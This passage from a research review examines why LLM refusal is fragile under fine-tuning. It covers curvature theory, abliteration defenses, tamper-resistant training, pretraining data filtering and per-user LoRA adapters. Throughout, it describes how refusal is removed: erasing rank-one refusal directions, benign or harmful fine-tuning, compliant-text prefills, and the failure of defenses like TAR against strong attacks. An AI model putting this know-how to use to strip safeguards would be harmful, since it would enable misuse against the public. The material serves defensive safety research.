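These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' pruning, which removed refusal and left most other abilities intact. Both sets of results show that general ability also needs the largest directions. The pruning worked only after Wei and colleagues subtracted what ordinary answers use, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by size without that subtraction. The difference between an aligned model and its base model also includes everything else taught in post-training, such as following instructions, so examining the largest changes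 is a poor way to find something specific to refusal.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found no distinct safety subspace in activations, which is similarly hard to reconcile with the refusal direction. They compared the main directions of activations on math problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for the math problems.

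A model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if its activations on both have the same main directions. Suppose activations have the form (±10, ±10, 1) on harmful requests and (±10, ±10, −1) on harmless ones. The first two entries account for 99.5 percent of the squared size in both groups, so the main directions are identical. But the third entry separates the groups perfectly, and a later layer could use it to trigger refusal. Something like this may happen in OLMo 3, where Reblitz-Richardson found little variance along the refusal direction.

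The evidence counts against a large, self-contained safety subspace but is compatible with a small one that remains after subtracting what other abilities use. Either way, sharing weights with other abilities doesn't explain why refusal weakens. Benign fine-tuning usually improves the task it trains on, and if refusal used exactly the same weights as that task, it could just as easily improve too.

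### Whether curvature steers training toward sensitive weights

In February 2026, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed a reason why even unrelated training would reach the weights that safety depends on. Their theory starts from how much safety a small change in the weights costs. They define the safety loss as the drop in the average log probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. Close to the aligned model, this is approximately

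safety loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the change in all the weights, written as one long vector. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. If only a few directions have large values in F, safety is sensitive to movement along those directions and nearly indifferent to the rest.

A random update would almost never do much harm. If d of a model's n weight-space dimensions are sensitive, a random step has on average a fraction d/n of its squared length in them. With 1,000 sensitive dimensions in a model of 7 billion weights, that fraction is about one in seven million. Springer and colleagues prove that large departures from this average are very unlikely. Benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal, so its updates can't be behaving like random ones.

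Their explanation is that the direction of training changes as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

Δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg can have one. The weights then move in those directions by an amount that grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴.

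Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let x be a weight that matters for a new task and y a weight that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − 0.1xy

At the start, changing y has no effect on L, so training only raises x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers L, so training starts to raise y too. For small training times t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². A safety loss of 50y² is then about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, so safety can appear to collapse suddenly even though the process is smooth.

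Springer and colleagues call the combination of requirements the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend on a few sharply curved directions, the initial gradient must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must push training into them with at least a certain strength, γ. Under these requirements, movement into the sensitive directions is at least

½ γ t² − ε t

minus terms of order t cubed, where ε bounds the initial gradient's component in those directions. The guarantee says nothing until t exceeds 2ε/γ. It also covers only a short stretch of training near the aligned model.

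Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as structurally inevitable, but this is true only where the condition holds, and they didn't measure γ in a real model because the calculation required too much computation. The proof also treats training as a smooth path, whereas real training takes separate steps on small batches of data. In its simplest form, the proof assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers, so any change in those answers counts as a loss. Real models' answers aren't ideal, and fine-tuning sometimes makes them safer, as math training did for one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Qwen models. Springer and colleagues say their main results extend to weaker assumptions.

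To test parts of the theory, they estimated F from the gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and found that a few directions dominated. Some of that concentration comes from the sample size, because a matrix estimated from 100 examples can't have a rank above 100. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven data sets and computed an overlap score, Δᵀ F Δ, for each update from the compressed weight changes. The table shows the harmfulness of the Llama model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

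| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random math problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by their gradients | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the data sets that made the models more harmful, except for the selected Alpaca examples. The score had no clear relationship to harmfulness with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect this is because LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, as Shuttleworth and colleagues had found, so an F measured before training no longer describes the model well. They also suggest that LoRA may depend more on the curvature effect, which the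 score doesn't capture.

This is a serious gap for personal adapters. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight change, so it can be used to assess a model after training but not to screen a data set beforehand. The score isn't adjusted for the size of the update, so doubling the update quadruples the score, and part of its success may only reflect how far each data set moved the weights.

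A high score also does not show that curvature moved the weights toward the sensitive directions, because an update that headed straight for them from the first step would score high too. Tracking the weights throughout training would help distinguish the two cases, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how movement toward dangerous directions accumulates. The directions themselves may also shift during training. *RefusalGuard* therefore distinguishes between harmful requests, whose activations can move out of the region that triggers refusal, and the region itself, which can change.

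### Does it matter which benign examples the model sees?

Guo and colleagues also use the Fisher matrix, but they locate the damage near the model's output. Their September 2026 paper argues against gradient conflict, a common explanation which holds that a few unusual examples in a benign data set cause most of the damage because they push the weights in much the same way as harmful examples would.

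Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were fine-tuned on Alpaca examples, starting either from the published model or from versions given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows compliance with harmful requests before and after the Alpaca fine-tuning.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
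| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

To test the role of gradient conflict, they used two published methods to rank the Alpaca examples by conflict, then fine-tuned the Llama models on the 100 most conflicting, the 100 least conflicting, or 100 random examples. They report that all three types of sample broke safety to a comparable degree. Their detailed figures compare only the random and least conflicting samples, and the least conflicting did less damage in five of six comparisons. On average, the models complied with about 60 percent of harmful requests after training on the least conflicting examples and about 74 percent after random ones. Conflict evidently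 makes the damage worse, but even the least conflicting examples left compliance above 52 percent in every case.

This fits Springer and colleagues' claim that training can reach sensitive weights without initially heading toward them. But the choice of examples mattered far more in their experiments, where 100 Alpaca examples selected by their gradients raised the Llama 3.2 3B model's harmfulness to 3.70 and 100 random ones raised it only to 1.76. One possible reason is how hard each team trained its models. In Guo and colleagues' runs, full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the published Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, a loss of about a third of its margin over guessing. Training that damages a model this broadly may break refusal whatever the examples are. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found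 that even seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning setup can change safety scores by surprising amounts, so small differences between such studies mean little.

Guo and colleagues then measured sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, for each part of the model, separately for refusals and for answers to science questions. The most important direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science answers. Both estimates used 100 examples, so sample size can't explain the gap, but wording might, since refusals are worded more alike than science answers. After full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the sharpness for refusals was 11.2 times higher in the final layer's MLP output matrix, while the middle layers became flatter. For science answers, sharpness in the final layer was only 1.2 times higher.

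They conclude that benign training disrupts the last step from recognizing harm to refusing. The sharpening could instead result from lost refusals, because the estimate uses gradients on fixed refusal texts. The gradient for a word the model gives probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p, and the Fisher matrix depends on its square. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, that square grows a hundredfold. A model that has become less likely to refuse would therefore look sharper even if the sharpness played no part in the change. This doesn't explain why the increase appeared only in the last layers, so the location may still be informative.

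Two experiments on activations support the idea that benign fine-tuning disrupts refusal in the later layers. Guo and colleagues tracked which first words the model favored at each layer for harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of complying words rose earlier and ended higher. In the other experiment, they copied the aligned model's activation at the answer's first position into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying at the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the aligned model's preference for refusing words, but this is nearly guaranteed because almost no computation remains after that layer. Copying at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model were still shifting the outcome toward compliance.

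This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that late MLPs write much of the refusal signal. It would also explain why freezing scattered weights has so little effect, since some of the weights left free affect those late layers. But the differences that Cao and colleagues saw began in earlier layers, so the late layers may only be where an earlier change becomes visible in the output.

Guo and colleagues also restored refusal easily. Ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusing phrase cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama model with the most extra safety training, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the one with 256 extra examples. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning did not erase the model's knowledge of harm. However, Qi and colleagues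 found that a refusing opening also works on base models, so the phrase may just trigger an ordinary pattern of text.

LoRA did much less damage than full fine-tuning at 100 examples, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the limits it places on changes near the output. LoRA may also have learned less from so few examples, because they set its learning rate at only four times that of full fine-tuning, well below the ratio that worked best for Thinking Machines. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the published Llama model complied with 44.8 percent of harmful requests, so it had lost much of its refusal even though all its original weights were frozen. It kept most of its general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling only from 68.6 to 65.3 percent.

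## Can models be trained so that small updates no longer remove refusal?

Researchers disagree about why refusal is so fragile. The cause may be how developers train it, in which case better safety training should make it last. Or fine-tuning may easily undo any behavior of this kind, as Springer and colleagues argue from the curvature of the loss. Better safety training would then only slow the damage. Attempts to build sturdier models offer some evidence about which explanation is right.

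### How repeated openings concentrate refusal

Most refusals in safety training data begin with the same few words. Labunets argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in a few directions. The argument starts from the loss on the first token of an example refusal. Its gradient with respect to the model's final activation is

gradient = expected token vector − target token vector

The model scores each token in its vocabulary using a fixed vector for that token. The target vector is the one for the token that begins the example refusal. The expected vector is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the tokens. The gradient depends on the difference between these two vectors. If every refusal begins with "I", the target vector is the same in every example. The gradients then point in nearly the same direction unless the model's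 predictions differ a lot between requests, so training moves the activations on all harmful requests the same way.

Labunets measures the repetition with a matrix that has one row for each example and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that begins the refusal and zeros elsewhere. For this matrix,

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening token)

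No row has more than one nonzero entry, so the squared singular values are the numbers of refusals that begin with each token. Their sum is the total number of refusals and the largest is the count for the most common opening, so the stable rank is the total divided by that count. If all 80 refusals in a data set begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/80, or 1. If four openings begin 20 refusals each, it is 80/20, or 4. If 60 refusals begin with "I" and the other 20 each begin differently, there are 21 openings but the stable rank is only 80/60, or about 1.33. Adding a few unusual refusals therefore barely raises the stable rank while one opening dominates. In Qi and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 7B Chat, at least 96.1 percent of answers to harmful requests began with "I", so the stable rank of its openings was 1.04 or less.

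The lemma describes the training data, but a model's predictions and token vectors could distort the pattern. Labunets checked whether it held in OLMo 2 1B, a small chat model. Pairing the same 80 harmful requests with more varied refusals raised the stable rank of the gradients at the last layer. The stable rank in a middle layer was about twice that at the last layer.

Training on first tokens explains some of the refusal direction but not all of it. On harmful requests, Labunets compared the change a training step makes to the activations with the gap between those activations and the average for harmless requests. Across 60 requests, both the changes and the gaps had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. In the middle layer, the main direction of the training changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

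Labunets tested whether more varied refusals are harder to remove by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60 percent of the time, then erased that copy's refusal direction. The copies with more varied openings lost fewer refusals.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OLMo 2 1B had already been through ordinary safety training, so the new refusals may have relied partly on an existing mechanism. The experiment also erased only one direction, and an attacker who erased several might do better against a model whose refusals are more spread out. Labunets doubts that variety alone would be a complete defense.

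Varied openings might also add less protection to a large model, where refusal may already depend on several directions, as Winninger suggests.

### Longer and deeper refusals

Developers can also change what comes after the opening. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on extended refusals. (Abliteration means removing refusal by erasing a direction from the weights.) An extended refusal describes the topic neutrally, declines to help, and then explains why helping would be wrong. The training data had 4,289 extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers to harmless requests. The table shows how many of 550 harmful questions each model refused.

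| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after erasure | Extended refusals, before → after erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues think longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more directions. In the smallest model, erasing the refusal direction shrank the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless requests by 38 percent after ordinary training and by 13 percent after training on longer refusals.

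The extended refusals may have helped because their first token varies with the request, as Labunets recommends. For example, a refusal about email spoofing begins with "Email spoofing". The experiment can't separate the effect of varied openings from that of length or explanation.

Some of the responses still counted as refusals after erasure may also be damaged answers. Only 89 percent of the Llama model's responses were coherent after erasure, and its MMLU score had fallen from 46.4 to 41.8 percent. The judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, so a response that described the topic harmlessly and then trailed off would probably count as a refusal. Even so, erasure had produced a compliant and undamaged model when the refusals were ordinary ones, and it did not do so here.

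Qi and colleagues' deeper safety training teaches a model to break off a harmful answer partway through. In a more demanding test, fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo this training.

### Resisting erasure is not the same as resisting training

Erasing a direction is a fixed operation, so a defense only has to ensure that the model can refuse without the erased direction. Further training adapts to the model, because its gradients depend on how the model currently produces refusals. If a defense spreads refusal from one direction across ten, the gradients from examples of compliance will act on all ten.

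Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, present a defense that illustrates the difference. Their method makes the refusal direction hard to find by bringing activations on harmful and harmless requests closer together along it. They measure how far apart the two groups are by

separability = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 16/2, or 8. Moving the averages until they are 1 apart lowers it to 0.5. Each training step reduces the separability of the requests that are still easiest to separate, while other parts of the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

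Cao and colleagues found that refusal weakened as the two groups moved together just before the answer. INSEP also brings the groups together, but it trains the model to keep refusing as the gap closes, so refusal has to come to depend on something other than that gap.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the weights, and the fifth began the model's answer with compliant text. INSEP had the best average score. The score also counted whether answers were coherent and direct, so a model couldn't do well by writing nonsense. The researchers did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they describe as a separate threat.

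INSEP may not stop fine-tuning from removing refusal. It makes its changes with a rank-32 adapter, so an update of rank 32 or less could reverse them exactly. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find that update, but limiting training to rank 32 would not rule it out.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another defense, which repeatedly disables every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse without them. This should give the model several ways to refuse. Fine-tuning could still weaken them all at once, because a training example that rewards compliance penalizes every one of them.

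Hossain and colleagues tested this distinction on a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had hardened with ReFAT, a method that simulates the removal of refusal during training. ReFAT gave no clear protection across the study's wider set of attacks, most of which retrain the weights. Conversely, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models hardened against fine-tuning could still lose much of their refusal without any further training.

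### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is designed to withstand fine-tuning attacks. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for several steps, then adjusts the starting weights so that the model would still be safe after those steps. A separate loss term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The developers tested TAR against up to 26 simulated attackers, many of which were not used in training.

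But a real attacker can train for longer or differently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

In their own tests, the published TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a worst StrongREJECT score of about 0.76, down only slightly from 0.88. Even before any attack, it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from the model being less able to give useful answers to harmful requests.

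Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two lowered the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9 percent, but the models still became highly harmful after attacks. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level in both chat models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two.

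These runs used the settings from each defense's original paper, which might not suit a new model. So Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defenses, TAR and Booster, and tested them against a strong and a weak form of harmful fine-tuning. The weak form was a short run on almost entirely harmless data. Against it, Booster lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, and TAR lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Every defended model still scored at least 0.82 against the strong form.

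These defenses can therefore help when a few harmful examples slip into an otherwise ordinary data set, but they don't stop someone who controls the training and wants to remove refusals. This fits the view that fragility is built into fine-tuning, though it doesn't prove it. A fairer test of the other view would be to run the same attacks on models with varied openings, extended refusals and deeper safety training. If these models did no better than ordinary ones, the wording and depth of refusals could hardly be the main problem.

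### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can instead limit what a model is able to do if it stops refusing. They remove documents on a hazardous subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject well.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the pretraining data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter flagged documents containing terms linked to biological threats and, in one version, sent some of them to a classifier for a second check. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of pretraining documents with no visible loss of general ability. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

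The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining resisted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

These results concern knowledge rather than refusal, since the models had no chat training and were tested on factual questions. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without special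 knowledge.

The difference also makes sense because an update that removes refusal can use knowledge already in the model, so it has to supply less than an update that must add missing knowledge from the training data.

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a later safeguard that made the model worse at using such information, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents containing that information.

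### How long filtering holds

Ten thousand steps may not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filtering would take less than 100 dollars of computing. This excludes the cost of obtaining suitable data, which may be higher. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data and tests they used cost over 200,000 dollars to create.

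Maiwald and colleagues also trained their own models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. This filtering hurt performance on viral proteins but had little effect on performance on others. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. The cost of this training rose with model size but was only about 80 dollars for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

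In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the *Deep Ignorance* models were resistant because they lacked information. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, but some learn faster than others under the same training. A model's resistance can therefore depend partly on how its weights represent the function. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about a task can still learn it in one step, so removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

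They then rewrote the weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in an equivalent form and fine-tuned it. It reached 69.3 percent accuracy on its training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 percent. Their conclusion that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own seems too strong, because only the filtered model had its weights rewritten to train faster, and it still scored 54 percent on new questions to the unfiltered model's 60. The runs were also short, with three for each condition. The result does show that a step count measured with one training method can't be treated as a property of the model.

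Other teams have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering removed more medical ability than document filtering for the same loss of ability in biology. Restoring medical ability in their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

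*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by using the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 pretraining steps, it took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
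| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the required training by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. This trend is promising, but Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression in the largest model, so the results for different sizes aren't strictly comparable. The largest model also still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion it had been trained on.

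A model trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse questions about the subject that was removed. When Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model did, and they still answered ordinary ones. Those with document filtering did worse and refused many ordinary questions too. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar, which is easier than telling subtle kinds of medical question apart. Nothing suggests that these refusals would survive fine-tuning any better than others. But if fine-tuning removed them, the model would still know little medicine, since models with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams.

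## How much a personal adapter can change

A service with personal adapters fine-tunes its model separately for each user. It stores one copy of the model and one small adapter file per user. When a request arrives, the server loads that user's file, applies it to the frozen weights and generates the answer.

Customers of commercial fine-tuning services already get something close to this. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes a provider that aligns a model once, then trains an adapter on each customer's uploaded examples, typically with LoRA. The provider doesn't repeat the expensive alignment training afterwards, so it implicitly assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests. A provider could check this for each adapter if it had a few hundred customers, but checking would be a much larger job with a million.

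### One small file per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues proposed the design in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) and called it OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers LoRA and other methods that train few parameters. They wanted users to own the personal part of their model, and that part to capture habits that a few past examples in a prompt would miss.

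The first stage of training teaches Llama 2 7B a task with data from other users and merges the result into the weights. The second stage freezes those weights and trains a rank-8 adapter on one person's history. The adapter changes only the query and value matrices of each attention layer, which help determine which tokens the layer attends to and what information it copies from them.

Tan and colleagues tested personal adapters on seven tasks, such as tagging movies, predicting a star rating from a review and writing headlines in a journalist's style. They picked the most active users, whose average history ranged from 56 items for movie tagging to 960 for product ratings. Accuracy on movie tags rose from 48 to 60 percent, while headlines barely improved.

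Later research mostly tries to make the personal part smaller or to learn it from fewer examples. In *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) start every adapter from a shared one and penalize movement away from it, most strongly when the user has supplied few examples. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (October 2026) compare the storage that several designs need on Llama 2 7B and propose LINEUP, the last design in the table.

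| Design | What the service keeps for each user | Numbers per user | File per user | Shared by all users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPPU | A LoRA adapter | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 13 MB |
| PerFit | A learned shift in activations | 0.79 million | 1.6 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Per-Pcs | An adapter assembled from pieces of other users' adapters | 8.39 million | 16.8 MB | 908 MB |
| MTA | Merged adapters from other users plus a small private one | 9.99 million | 20 MB | 1,999 MB |
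| P2P | Nothing (a network generates the adapter on request) | 0 | 0 | 615 MB |
| LINEUP | A short code | 8 | 16 bytes | 151 MB |

The shared column leaves out the model itself. The figures for Per-Pcs and MTA come from the product-rating task, and the others come from sorting news articles.

### Why a low rank does not protect refusal

The OPPU figure is easy to check. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and its query and value matrices each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A rank-8 correction to a matrix of that size has 65,536 trained numbers, so

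numbers per user = 65,536 × 2 matrices × 32 layers = 4,194,304

The adapter's 4.2 million numbers take up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each, or about 0.06 percent of the model. The same kind of adapter has about 3.4 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, because that model's value matrices have only 1,024 rows.

The OPPU adapter is a small file, but it is much larger than an edit needs to be to change refusal. The 4,096 numbers in the refusal direction determine the whole rank-one edit, and the adapter has about a thousand times as many. Erasing five directions takes a rank-five edit, which is still below the adapter's rank of eight. Trained rank-one adapters have also been enough to add refusal to reasoning models and, in Lu and colleagues' experiments, to remove it.

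The OPPU adapter can't reproduce the rank-one edit exactly, because the query and value matrices don't write to the residual stream directly. But the outputs of a value matrix pass through another matrix, W_O, which does. Changing the value matrix by BA therefore adds roughly

W_O B A x

to the stream, apart from the weights that attention gives each token. If A responds to harmful requests and W_O B points away from refusal, even a rank-one change of this kind weakens the refusal signal. Training evidently finds some such route, since Cao and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices and often weakened refusal.

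The rank also does little to limit how closely an adapter can fit one person's data. The OPPU task with the most text to learn is writing titles for scholarly papers. The average history for that task held 443 titles of about 10 tokens each, or roughly 4,600 tokens of output. The adapter therefore has about 900 trained numbers per output token, and it would still have more than 100 at rank one.

A small adapter therefore uses few resources, but its size doesn't show that it is safe. The type of adapter may matter more. IA3 had little effect on safety when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained it on harmful answers. OPPU also worked with IA3, although LoRA usually gave better personalization.

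The effect on refusal also depends on the training data. OPPU's tasks resemble the narrow ones that mostly left refusal intact in Cao and colleagues' study. An adapter for a general assistant would probably learn from conversations, which look more like general instructions. Cao and colleagues trained 21 LoRA versions on each instruction set. Refusal weakened in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca and 18 of those trained on Dolly, both general sets, and in 15 of those trained on coding instructions.

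It is harder to judge whether a personal adapter is trained on enough examples to weaken safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety. But in Guo and colleagues' LoRA tests of two published models, 100 examples did no measurable harm, while 5,000 removed much of the Llama model's refusal. Most OPPU histories contain between 100 and 5,000 examples. Someone who has 14 exchanges a day with an assistant would reach 5,000 in a year.

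### How much of an adapter is personal

If different users' adapters changed the model in much the same way, a provider might be able to study those changes once instead of user by user. Tan and colleagues found cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.7 between users' adapters. These similarities may overstate what the users have in common, because adapters that start from the same random matrix A are already similar before training.

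Sui and colleagues compared the products BA instead, which avoids most of this problem. They trained OPPU adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four tasks. For each matrix, they found the 32 directions in the 4,096-dimensional output space that one group of users' updates used most, then measured how much of other users' updates lay along them. These directions accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the other users' updates' squared norm, compared with 0.8 percent for random directions.

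Much of this overlap has little to do with who the users are. As a control, Sui and colleagues shuffled everyone's examples into made-up users and trained adapters for them. The directions from these adapters still captured 38 to 54 percent of real users' updates, so adapters trained on the same task from the same starting point evidently have a lot in common whoever supplied the data. Grouping the examples by real person added another 14 to 21 percentage points.

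They also found that no fixed set of shared directions was best for everyone, or even for one user. For two of the tasks, they took the eight leading directions in each matrix and estimated whether strengthening each one would improve the answer to a given query. The resulting rankings were more strongly correlated within a user than between users (0.40 versus 0.06 for news articles, 0.15 versus 0.01 for movie tags), but most of the variation was between queries from the same user (61 percent for news, 83 percent for movies).

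LINEUP, which builds on these findings, trains 32 shared rank-4 updates on many users' data. It uses a user's history to shortlist updates and the current request to decide how to mix four of them. Eight numbers specific to the user then control a small correction to the activations in one to three middle layers. LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures across six tasks, though some margins were small. On movie tags, it was 64.5 percent accurate, compared with 61.9 percent for OPPU and 63.2 percent for PerFit. For 1,024 users, it needs about 151 megabytes, while OPPU needs 8.6 gigabytes.

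The eight numbers contribute only a small part of LINEUP's personalization. Removing them lowered accuracy on movie tags from 64.5 to 63.4 percent. When the shortlist was also replaced with a random one, accuracy fell to 49.7 percent. Most of the personal information comes from the user's history, which the service still has to keep in some form.

None of these experiments tests refusal, and they use the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training. If the same pattern held in an aligned model, shared updates would have a practical advantage, because the provider could test 32 of them and a sample of mixtures before release, and users' data could not change them afterwards.

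The overlap would not make private adapters safe. If one of the common directions weakened refusal, it would do so for many users at once. The 32 to 46 percent of each update outside the common directions is also easily large enough to do damage. By the earlier estimates, erasing the refusal direction would make up only about 2 percent of the squared norm of an update as large as the one measured in GPT-3, so it could easily fail to show up in a measure of overlap.

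Eight numbers could be enough to weaken refusal too. LINEUP's correction adds a vector to the activations, which is also how researchers steer a model toward or away from refusal. Whether a user's eight numbers could do this depends on which directions the shared part makes available. A random eight-dimensional subspace would contain only about 0.2 percent of the refusal direction's squared length. LINEUP learns its subspace from data, so the overlap could differ, but a provider could measure it directly.

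### What researchers have measured directly

There appears to be no published test of refusal in adapters trained on individual real users' data. In the closest experiment, reported in *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to talk like one character. The characters came from a collection that averages about 1,700 examples per character. The average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98 to 75 percent.

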